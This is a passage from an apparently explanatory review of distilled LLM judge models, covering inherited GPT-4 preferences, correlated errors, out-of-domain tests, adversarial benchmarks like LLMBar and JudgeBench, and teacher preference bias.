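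A fairer test compares each distilled judge with its own base model. If training only made the model better at grading, its correlations with GPT-4 and Claude should rise by similar amounts. If training also passed on GPT-4's particular preferences, the model's correlation with GPT-4 should rise more. The table gives both increases.

| Judge, compared with its base model | Vicuna Bench: GPT-4, Claude | MT-Bench: GPT-4, Claude | FLASK: GPT-4, Claude |
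|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | +0.119, +0.056 | +0.114, +0.075 | +0.176, +0.131 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | +0.180, +0.093 | +0.264, +0.121 | +0.169, +0.124 |
| Auto-J 13B | +0.166, +0.121 | +0.474, +0.377 | +0.191, +0.123 |
| Prometheus 13B | +0.307, +0.393 | +0.446, +0.479 | +0.223, +0.223 |

The larger Prometheus 2 moved 0.04 to 0.06 further towards GPT-4 than towards Claude on all three tests, and the smaller one moved 0.05 to 0.14 further. Most of the movement was towards both GPT-4 and Claude, which suggests that the judges mainly improved at grading. The extra movement towards GPT-4 is what we would expect if they had also learned to copy it. This probably understates the copying, because GPT-4 and Claude correlate at about 0.7, so copying GPT-4 also moves a judge towards Claude.

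Prometheus 13B doesn't fit the pattern, since it moved at least as far towards Claude as towards GPT-4 on every test. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' evidence that training on intended scores passes on little of GPT-4's live grading. Auto-J, which learned from live verdicts, moved 0.05 to 0.10 further towards GPT-4. Prometheus 2 also learned from intended scores, but its feedback on pairs was written by the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is also the reference here. That feedback may have passed on some of GPT-4's preferences. The difference could also come from the base models.

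The numbers are too uncertain to settle the question. Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench have only 80 prompts each, and Kim and colleagues report no error bars, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. Their paper also gives Mixtral's FLASK correlation with GPT-4 as 0.483 in one place and 0.507 in another. Using the higher figure reduces the extra movement towards GPT-4 on FLASK from 0.045 to 0.021.

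### Models share errors without sharing a teacher

Claude's closeness to GPT-4 is part of a wider pattern of models making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025, a different group from the makers of Prometheus), compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They would do so a third of the time by chance, because each question had three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across companies.

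In that study, a Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. A control model could therefore have an undisclosed connection to the teacher, which would hide what the judge inherited from the teacher.

To measure shared errors fairly, researchers have to allow for accuracy, because two accurate judges agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called *error consistency*, which was designed for comparing image classifiers with people:

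$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \text{acc}_1\,\text{acc}_2 + (1-\text{acc}_1)(1-\text{acc}_2)$$

The observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. In the invented example, GPT-4 is right by the human reference on 80% of pairs and judges A and B on 70%, so the expected overlap is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Judge A's observed overlap with GPT-4 is 0.86, which gives an error consistency of 0.63. Judge B's is 0.70, which gives 0.21. Even B, which agrees with people on half of the disputed pairs, shares more errors with GPT-4 than chance would produce, because a judge with independent errors would agree with people on 70% of those pairs.

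Error consistency works for choices between two answers, where there is only one way to be wrong. On a five-point scale, it counts a 1 and a 5 as the same mistake if the right score is 3. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can use the probabilities that models assign to each option. Using CAPA, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

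Newer models from different companies can make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with a known preferred answer for each pair. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, and their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. That is not far below the 0.65 correlation between judge A and GPT-4 in the invented example, where A follows GPT-4 on nine of every ten disputed pairs.

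Pairs of one frontier judge and one small open judge had an error correlation of only 0.07, so a small open model starts out sharing few errors with a strong one. If its errors correlate strongly with its teacher's after distillation, that is a large change. Part of the change could still come from the model getting better at judging, since accurate judges resemble each other.

Hossain and colleagues also trained three small open models as judges with a reinforcement-learning method, and the models' errors became slightly less alike (0.153 on average, down from 0.174). Training a model to judge therefore doesn't always make it share other judges' errors. But accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, so the experiment can't show what happens when a small judge approaches the accuracy of a frontier model.

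Hard items explain some shared errors, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much they explain, using 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The errors of nine judges from seven model families correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli then shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, which kept the effect of difficulty but removed other causes of correlation. The correlation dropped to 0.06. Something other than difficulty for people makes models fail together, and nobody has yet established what.

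Judges from the same model family tend to share more errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A distilled judge and its teacher usually come from different families, so about 0.34 is a better baseline than zero for deciding whether a capable judge shares too many errors with its teacher.

For scores, the comparison also has to account for how often each judge gives each score. If a judge gives most answers a 3, it will repeat many of another judge's wrong 3s. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) estimates this effect from how often a judge gives the same wrong score to other answers with the same criterion and correct label. Language-model judges repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper kind of grader, compared with the 50.3% expected from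 their scoring tendencies alone.

### How to run the disputed-items test

The direct test is to run a distilled judge on items where its teacher and people disagree, and count how often it agrees with each. The human labels have to be good because labeling errors are concentrated in these items. Suppose GPT-4 picks the answer most people would prefer on 85% of pairs, a single rater does so on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 22% of pairs, with GPT-4 wrong on 13.5% of all pairs and the rater wrong on 8.5%. A perfect judge would then agree with the rater on only 61% of the disputed pairs. Using the majority vote of three such raters would raise that to 86%.

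DashJudge's results show the same difficulty in real data. The model matched the raters' majority label on 92.3% of pairs where all three raters agreed, but on only 66.0% of pairs where they split two to one. Sixteen of its 20 errors were on split pairs, where the majority label might have been different with other raters.

One remedy is to have people judge the difficult items again. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this when comparing a judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra. In a 990-item subset, people who couldn't see the benchmark's labels re-judged every item that at least one of the two judges had got wrong, plus a sample of those both had got right. The new judgements favoured GPT-6 Astra over JEV more than the old labels had, by 1.7 points of accuracy in one comparison and 3.3 in another. Without this step, a judge could be marked wrong for agreeing with a strong teacher when the label is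 faulty.

The test should also exclude GPT-4's random errors. If GPT-4 chose the wrong answer once but would choose the right one on a second try, a faithful copy of GPT-4 would agree with people on that pair. The test should therefore run GPT-4 several times on each pair, with the answers in both orders, and keep only the pairs on which its verdict is stable and differs from the majority human verdict.

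A raw count wouldn't show that the judge got its preferences from GPT-4, because Claude would probably agree with GPT-4 on many of these pairs too. The distilled judge could be compared with its base model, but a weak base model may be close to guessing on hard pairs. A better control is the same base model trained on human labels until it agrees with people as often as the distilled judge does. If the distilled judge agrees with GPT-4 clearly more often than this control, the likely cause is its training on GPT-4's verdicts.

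Training the same base model on two different teachers gives more convincing evidence. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) used this design in particle physics, where classifiers sort sprays of particles called jets. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same model trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet they should have rejected, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added, so a judge could likewise come to agree more with people while inheriting specific faults from GPT-4.

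The equivalent experiment for judges would be to train one copy of a model on GPT-4's verdicts and another on Claude's, then test both on pairs where GPT-4 and Claude disagree. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) came close by training judges with GPT-3.5 as an alternative teacher, but it measured favouritism towards the teacher's own answers.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), chatbots learned from a judge's rewards, and each judge rewarded wrong answers from the chatbot it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. This gap shows that those errors were specific to one judge, with the other judges serving as the control, as Claude does for Prometheus 2. But a chatbot trained on rewards keeps whatever answers its judge accepts, which pushes it towards that judge's blind spots more strongly than imitating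 the judge's verdicts would.

The test would need more data than most human-labelled sets provide. Suppose the distilled judge and its control disagree on 60 of 200 pairs where GPT-4 and people disagree, and the distilled judge agrees with GPT-4 on 40 of those 60. The difference is (40 − 20) / √60, or about 2.6 standard errors, which is enough to detect. Getting 200 such pairs takes about 1,000 comparisons if GPT-4 matches people 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues' first-turn data from MT-Bench would yield only about 130 after excluding ties, all from the same 80 questions.

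## Testing the judge outside its own training data

On an in-domain test set, a judge can agree with both GPT-4 and people without assessing the answers. Suppose the training answers come from five chatbots, and the best of the five wins 80% of its comparisons whether GPT-4 or people judge them. A judge that learned to recognise that chatbot's style and always chose its answer would agree with GPT-4 on 80% of those comparisons, and with people on 80%. Testing the judge on answers from unfamiliar chatbots would probably reveal this, which a test on the same five couldn't do.

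PandaLM's test comes close to this case, because its answers come from the same five model families as the training answers. Huang and colleagues found that a small classifier nearly matched much larger models on most in-domain tests, which also suggests that shortcuts exist. To test whether a judge relies on them, researchers have to change something that it could have memorized.

### Swapping the test sets

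Huang and colleagues ran the published versions of four judges on one another's test sets, changing the prompts only as much as each format required. The first three columns give the percentage of verdicts that match the labels, and the last gives a Pearson correlation.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) | Auto-J's test (human labels) | Prometheus's test, new rubrics (intended scores) |
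|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, choosing between two answers | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57 | 64.36 | 42.7 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4 | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.743 |

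Judges did worst when the answer format changed. Prometheus was trained only on single answers, and when it had to choose between two, it did worse than random guessing. It probably often failed to produce a usable choice. When it scored the two answers separately, it beat JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5 on Auto-J's test. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only on pairs, and their scores for single answers correlated with the labels at about 0.38. Kim and colleagues got 0.45 on the same data from a Llama-2-Chat 13B not trained as a judge.

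Among the three judges that trained on pairs, the losses were smaller but varied more. JudgeLM was 2 points behind GPT-4 on its own test, 8 behind on PandaLM's and 12 behind on Auto-J's. PandaLM was 7 points behind on its own test and about 17 behind on the other two. Auto-J stayed within 7 points of GPT-4 on all three tests and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J trained on answers from a wider range of models, but it is also nearly twice the size of the other two, so the table can't show which of these helped.

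The choice of reference labels also changes which judge scores higher. JudgeLM leads Auto-J by almost 5 points on the test with GPT-4's labels but trails it by 4 on PandaLM's human-labelled test.

Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM outperforms GPT-4 on PandaLM's test without any training on PandaLM's data, but Huang and colleagues found that it scored almost 8 points below GPT-4. Huang and colleagues tested only the smallest JudgeLM, and the two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4 or different prompts.

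Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, where the labels are people's votes. JudgeLM matched 48.7% of the votes, Auto-J 51.7%, Prometheus 53.2% and PandaLM 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges have overfitted to their own formats and lost the ability to generalise. But the low scores alone don't show a loss, because the experiment didn't include the base models before judge training, and the judges may never have been much good at this task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-Chat 13B without judge training matched 52.3% of MT-Bench votes and Prometheus 13B matched 57.7%.

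### Changing the criterion and the prompt

A general-purpose model grades differently when its instructions change. To test whether distilled judges do too, Huang and colleagues gave Auto-J and Prometheus two narrower tasks. The judges had to spot invented facts in answers, summaries and dialogues on HaluEval, and toxic messages on ToxicChat. Each judge did each task once with a prompt adapted to the criterion and once with its ordinary prompt.

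The adapted prompt did slightly worse in all eight comparisons, lowering Auto-J's accuracy by at most 1.4 points and Prometheus's by at most 4.1. On the HaluEval tasks, Prometheus scored between 44.5% and 53.4%, and GPT-4 scored between 72% and 84.5%, although Prometheus's makers designed it to grade by a custom criterion. Huang and colleagues infer that both judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions, and that fine-tuning on a single task had turned them into classifiers for that task.

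SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two answers, is an exception. The adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy there from 71.77% to 86.88%, so Auto-J evidently followed the new criterion. On HaluEval it may have been unable to recognise invented facts, in which case no wording of the prompt would have helped.

The better evidence for Huang and colleagues' view is that JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first, as they normally do, when the prompt told them to explain their reasoning first. GPT-3.5 followed the instruction and gained 2.7 points on JudgeLM's test and 5.6 on PandaLM's.

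The effect of adding worked examples to the prompt is weaker evidence. They lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.39% to 68.57% on its own test and from 68.17% to 41.14% on PandaLM's, but they also lowered GPT-4's by 11 points on PandaLM's test. Distilled judges are also sensitive to the prompt's wording. In Thakur and colleagues' study, JudgeLM went from strict to lenient between two versions of the prompt. A user can therefore get different verdicts by changing the prompt, but those verdicts may not follow its instructions.

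### When the worse answer looks better

LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, and checked each pair by hand. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 80 pairs without knowing the intended answer, they agreed on 94%, compared with 63% for two people on MT-Bench.

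In one pair, the instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. One answer is just "96", which is correct. The other is a fluent paragraph on how to calculate a cube's surface area, which ends with the formula 6*s*² but never gives the number. Zeng and colleagues made this pair by finding a similar instruction in the same dataset (how do you calculate the surface area of a cube?) and using its answer as the second one.

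The researchers made 134 pairs this way and called them Neighbor. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote an answer meant to look right but be unhelpful. The researchers wrote the Manual pairs themselves. They took another 100 pairs, called Natural, from existing preference datasets and removed or corrected any pair without a clearly better answer.

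The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the better answer. Huang and colleagues ran the distilled judges, and the GPT-3.5 column comes from Zeng and colleagues.

| Set (number of pairs) | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (100) | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor (134) | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 64.2 |
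| GPTInst (92) | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 29.3 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut (47) | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 76.6 |
| Manual (46) | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 37.0 | 75.0 |

On the four adversarial sets, the distilled judges chose the better answer 16.5% to 46.8% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 64.2% to 76.6% of the time. On GPTInst, JudgeLM was right on 26.1% of pairs and GPT-4 on 76.6%, so they must have disagreed on at least half of them. The distilled judges therefore disagreed with both people and GPT-4 on some pairs, and copying GPT-4's preferences can't fully explain their mistakes.

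PandaLM is a separate case because it was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts, and GPT-3.5 also fails these tests. PandaLM's scores on Neighbor and GPTOut are within 1.5 points of GPT-3.5's, so it may well have inherited the weakness.

The training data is the most likely reason that judges that learned from GPT-4 do poorly on adversarial pairs. In ordinary comparisons, the more fluent and detailed answer is usually the better one. GPT-4's verdicts on such pairs therefore fit the rules "choose the correct answer" and "choose the polished answer" about equally well, and a small model will probably learn the second, which is easier. Human labels on ordinary pairs would leave the same ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues tested a model trained on people's preferences, and it chose the better answer on only 38.0% of the adversarial pairs. A sister model trained on labels from language models did so on 31.1%.

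Huang and colleagues suggest another cause, that models trained to write fluent text also come to prefer it. Their DeBERTa classifier, which doesn't generate text, beat all four distilled judges on each of the four adversarial sets, but it scored below 50% on three of those sets.

The scores below 50% partly result from how Zeng and colleagues built the test. They ran ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair eight times and threw out the pair if most of the verdicts were right. The remaining pairs are ones ChatGPT tends to misjudge, and any judge with similar weaknesses will misjudge them too. These results therefore don't show that PandaLM prefers the worse answer five times out of six in normal use. On the Natural pairs, which didn't go through this filter, the distilled judges still trailed GPT-4 by 23 to 40 points.

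The GPT-4 column raises the same doubt as Huang and colleagues' GPT-4 figures for Prometheus's test set. They label the column as the November 2023 version, but all five figures are identical to those Zeng and colleagues published for the June version with a plain prompt. If Huang and colleagues copied those figures, the comparison is better suited to Prometheus, because the June version generated its training data.

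### When both answers look alike

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and removes differences in style. It uses hard questions with known solutions, such as exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and *JudgeBench* pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the labels record verified correctness rather than anyone's preference. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

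Each judge evaluated all 350 pairs in both orders. If it picked different winners in the two orders, or called a tie both times, the pair counted as wrong.

| Judge | JudgeBench score (%) | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 13.14 | 29.14 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 25.14 | 59.71 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 35.71 | 38.00 |
| Auto-J 13B | 36.57 | 43.71 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.86 | 52.29 |
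| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.29 | 40.00 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.86 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompt that asks for its own solution first | 56.57 | – |

A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would be right in both orders 25% of the time, and all of these judges except PandaLM and the smallest JudgeLM did better than that. Tan and colleagues describe the distilled judges as significantly worse than random guessing, but they put random guessing at 50%. PandaLM scored low mainly because it called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

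The judges' bigger weakness is that the order of the answers sways them. Prometheus 2 7B picked the same answer in both orders on 47.7% of pairs. If those include every pair it judged correctly, it was right on 73% of them. Selection explains part of that 73%, since a judge is more likely to be consistent on easy pairs. Its training as a judge did help. Mistral 7B without that training chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored about 7%.

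JudgeLM and PandaLM were also limited to 2,048 tokens of input, so Tan and colleagues often had to cut off the beginnings of both answers.

JudgeBench doesn't list GPT-4, so it can't show how far the judges' verdicts differ from GPT-4's. GPT-4o's scores are only a rough substitute, and the test is biased against GPT-4o because it wrote all the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Even allowing for this bias, GPT-4o was wrong or inconsistent on over 40% of pairs, so a judge that perfectly copied a model of that quality would still have been poor at identifying correct answers.

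Stronger models have since done far better. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 80.86% in Tan and colleagues' tests. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven current general-purpose models, including Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B, scored between 67% and 94%. Those percentages are consistent with a test on JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions but not on the full set, and the scoring rule may differ from Tan and colleagues'. On the same 154 questions, the distilled judges in the table above scored between 9% and 42%.

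Newer judge models also handle LLMBar's kind of trick better. RewardBench, a collection of tests for models that rate answers, reuses LLMBar's adversarial pairs in its hard chat category. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), people verified its labels by hand. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that RISE-Judge scored 76.5% in that category with 7 billion parameters and 83.3% with 32 billion. Small judges can therefore pass such tests, although the pairs had been public since 2023 and may have been included in training data.

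*RewardBench 2* (2025) also scores judges on correctness, using 1,865 cases. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), five of the benchmark's six parts require the judge to pick one good answer out of four. No published study seems to have run PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J or Prometheus on *RewardBench 2*.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

A judge trained in 2023 learned from the answers of 2023 chatbots. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested what happens when the chatbots improve. They collected answers from a weaker, mostly older group of open models and a stronger, mostly newer group. On olympiad-style maths problems, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, each pair had a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the labels are based on verified correctness.

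GPT-4o, the teacher model, judged every pair several times, and Singh and colleagues used the known solutions to sort its judgements into right and wrong. They then trained three open models to imitate the right judgements and to prefer them to the wrong ones. Their judges therefore learned GPT-4o's way of reasoning without learning to repeat its wrong verdicts, unlike JudgeLM, which was trained on GPT-4's verdicts whether or not they were correct.

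The table shows how often each judge was right in both orders on maths questions that it hadn't seen in training.

| Base model | Training | Weaker models' answers (%) | Stronger models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.79 | 27.76 |
| | On weaker models' answers | 58.47 | 55.29 |
| | On stronger models' answers | 57.60 | 59.27 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.81 | 29.14 |
| | On weaker models' answers | 56.72 | 53.26 |
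| | On stronger models' answers | 58.82 | 60.86 |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.75 | 38.03 |
| | On weaker models' answers | 71.41 | 65.21 |
| | On stronger models' answers | 68.52 | 71.14 |

Judges trained on weaker models' answers lost 3 to 6 points when they judged stronger models' answers. The untrained models also lost 3 to 5 points, so part of the drop may come from the answers being harder to judge, though Singh and colleagues interpret it as a failure to generalise. Only Mistral-24B lost clearly more after training (6.2 points) than before it (2.7).

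Training on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on them by 4 to 8 points. It cost little on the weaker models' answers, where one judge gained 2 points and the other two lost 1 to 3. A developer who has to choose should therefore train on the most recent answers available. (The paper's text credits Mistral-24B with a 7.6-point gain under one training method, but its table of raw scores gives 4.4 for that case.)

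The losses were generally smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. For Mistral-24B, the drop from weaker to stronger models' answers was only 1 point. How quickly a judge goes out of date seems to depend on the subject. A study of two modestly different groups of models can't show how a 2023 judge would handle answers from 2026 models.

Unfamiliar questions caused larger losses. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on fresh answers to training questions and on questions the judges had never seen. The Mistral-24B judge trained and tested on stronger models' answers scored 81.31% on the familiar questions and 71.14% on the new ones. The two 8-billion-parameter judges lost about 6 points. The untrained models scored almost the same on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The judges had probably memorised some of the correct solutions during training, which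 helps with fresh answers to the same questions but not with new questions. A test set that repeats training questions can therefore inflate a judge's score by up to 10 points.

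## Testing for a preference for answers written by GPT-4

In one part of LLMBar, GPT-4 wrote the misleading answers, and four distilled judges chose the misleading answer more than half the time. They may be weak judges, but they may also have learned to favor GPT-4's writing style, in which case they would overrate GPT-4 and any chatbot that writes like it.

Liu, Li and colleagues named this second fault *teacher preference bias* in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They consider pairs in which the teacher wrote one answer and an unrelated model wrote the other. The judge is biased if

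$$P(y_s = y_{tg}) \gg P(y_{gt} = y_{tg})$$

where $y_s$ is the judge's choice, $y_{tg}$ is the teacher's answer and $y_{gt}$ is the correct choice. If GPT-4's answer is the better one in 63% of pairs, a judge that picks it 63% of the time isn't biased by this definition, and one that picks it 75% of the time probably is.

### Three biases that are easy to confuse

| Bias | Who judges | Whose answers get too much credit |
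|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | GPT-4 | GPT-4's |
| Teacher preference bias | An open model trained on GPT-4's judgements | GPT-4's |
| Preference leakage | GPT-4 | Those of chatbots trained on GPT-4's answers |

Any of these can occur without the others. For example, GPT-4 might overrate its own answers, but a judge trained on the Feedback Collection would have no training examples of GPT-4 favoring its own answers over others, because GPT-4 wrote every answer there.

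A judge can also learn teacher preference bias from a fair teacher. If GPT-4's answer is the better one in most of the training pairs, a small model that can't check the answers may learn to recognise GPT-4's style and always choose answers written in it, even when they are worse.

### Training one judge on two teachers

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on training data from two existing judges, Auto-J and Prometheus 2. They used about 3,400 pairs from Auto-J's data and 2,000 from the Preference Collection, Prometheus 2's pairwise data, and kept a tenth of each for validation. Both datasets came with feedback from GPT-4. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write feedback and pick winners for the same pairs, and trained a second judge on the result. The two judges were trained on the same questions and answers, and differed only in which model had assessed them.

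The main test was a filtered version of OffsetBias, an existing set of answer pairs. GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in each pair, from prompts that misled it about the task or told it to include factual errors or leave things out. Other models wrote the better answers, so a low score means that the judge often chose GPT-4's bad answer.

In one pair, the user asks for two possible topics for a persuasive essay. One response names gun control and plant-based diets. The other offers two themes for a classroom debate, with arguments for and against each and a paragraph on why they suit students. The trained judge chose the debate themes and wrote that they were deep, vivid and closer to what the user asked for.

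The table gives accuracy in percent. Arena is a sample of human votes from Chatbot Arena. The "same labels" rows use only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose the same winner.

| Training data | Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral as released) | – | 57.1 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| Auto-J pairs | GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 26.9 |
| Auto-J pairs | GPT-4 | 70.0 | 58.3 | 18.2 |
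| Auto-J pairs, same labels | GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 56.3 | 23.0 |
| Auto-J pairs, same labels | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 53.8 | 31.4 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| Preference Collection, same labels | GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | 53.3 | 32.0 |
| Preference Collection, same labels | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 24.7 |

GPT-4's judge did better than GPT-3.5's on both sets of human votes and worse on OffsetBias, whichever training data they used. Liu and colleagues conclude that it favours GPT-4's answers even when they are worse. With the Auto-J training data, its lead on human votes was half a point on MT-Bench and two points on Arena, which could easily be chance with at most 1,000 test pairs.

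### Checking the bias against human votes

Liu and colleagues also looked at the MT-Bench pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers. People chose GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time. The judge taught by GPT-4 with the Auto-J data chose it 75.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the judge taught by GPT-3.5 and 67.6% for the one taught by the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In the other three runs with GPT-4 as teacher, the judges chose it between 68.6% and 75.9% of the time.

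Part of the gap between judges and people comes from noise in the votes. Random mistakes pull any share towards 50%, so the true share of pairs in which GPT-4's answer was better is probably above 62.8%. Two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench's first-turn pairs with ties dropped. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, each person picked the better answer about 89% of the time. A true share *p* would then satisfy

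$$0.89\,p + 0.11\,(1 - p) = 0.628$$

which gives a *p* of about 66%. The judge that learned from GPT-3.5 is almost exactly there, and GPT-4's judge is 9 points above it.

Ties could also distort the human figure, because the paper groups ties with losses for GPT-4. Its appendix describes removing ties from MT-Bench, but if some remained in this subset, the human share is too low. That would make every judge look biased, since all of them have to pick a winner. Ties wouldn't explain why the judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts picks GPT-4's answers so much more often than the judges with other teachers.

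This is better evidence of bias than the OffsetBias scores, because chatbots wrote these answers in the ordinary way. But the paper gives no figure for the untrained Mistral on these pairs, so we can't tell how much of the preference came from training.

### Feedback or labels

GPT-4 could pass on its preferences through the winners it picks or the reasons it writes. The runs with identical labels separate these effects, because both judges in each run learned the same winners and only the written feedback differed. The judge trained on GPT-4's feedback still scored lower on OffsetBias, by 5.0 points with the Auto-J data and 7.3 points with the Preference Collection, so the feedback alone seems to be enough to cause the difference.

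Liu and colleagues add that the labels contribute too, since the gap was smaller in these runs than in the full ones. But it shrank only on the Auto-J data, from 8.7 points to 5.0, and grew on the Preference Collection, from 6.1 to 7.3. Even on the Auto-J data, it shrank because the GPT-3.5 judge got worse, from 26.9% to 23.0%, while GPT-4's judge hardly changed. If GPT-4's labels had been harming its judge, filtering them should have helped.

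Both datasets also limit how much of this bias can get into the labels. In the Preference Collection, GPT-4 wrote both answers in every pair, and the winner is the one written to earn the higher score. Auto-J's data keeps a GPT-4 label only if it matches a human one, though this filter can still tilt the data a little toward GPT-4's answers. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answer in 60 of 100 pairs. GPT-4 agrees on 57 of those and wrongly prefers its own answer in 15 of the other 40. The filter keeps the 57 + 25 = 82 pairs where GPT-4 and people agree, and GPT-4's answer wins about 70% of them instead of 60%.

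In one training example, GPT-4 compares two responses that check the claims in a text about the earth after humans disappear. It prefers the response that brings in climate change and credits it with richer information, deeper analysis and citations, although the response cites no source. A judge that learns to write feedback like this will look for detail first.

### How far the experiment supports the conclusion

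The untrained Mistral scored only 32.2% on OffsetBias, so it was already choosing GPT-4's bad answer about two-thirds of the time. Training on GPT-4's feedback lowered its score by 14 points with the Auto-J data and by 7 with the Preference Collection. Training on GPT-3.5's feedback lowered it by 5 points and 1 point. Qwen2.5-7B's feedback on the Auto-J pairs raised the score to 36.0%, and the resulting judge matched human votes on MT-Bench slightly more often than the one trained on GPT-4's feedback (71.5% against 70.0%). Training doesn't by itself make a judge prefer these bad answers, and the choice of teacher seems to matter, but most of the weakness was present before training.

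It is unclear why the untrained model had this preference. Mistral-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, possibly from examples that other chatbots wrote, so it may have been exposed to GPT-4's style. It may also just have been a poor judge that favored long answers.

All of the results come from one small student model and a few thousand training pairs, and have no error bars. If the filtered OffsetBias had fewer than about 420 pairs, the 6-point gap on the Preference Collection would be within the range of chance. The gap on the Auto-J data would need only about 175 pairs to exceed that range. The gaps are in the same direction in all four comparisons.

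It is harder to tell what OffsetBias measures. GPT-4 wrote every bad answer to look good, so a judge that prefers GPT-4's writing would make the same mistakes as one that prefers any polished text. GPT-4's own verdicts on these pairs would help. On the LLMBar pairs where GPT-4 wrote a misleading bad answer, it picked the right answer 76.6% of the time. If it did as well on OffsetBias, the judges trained on its verdicts can't have learned their mistakes by copying its verdicts on such pairs. They would more likely have learned a shortcut from its verdicts on ordinary pairs.

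### A control that separates authorship from polish

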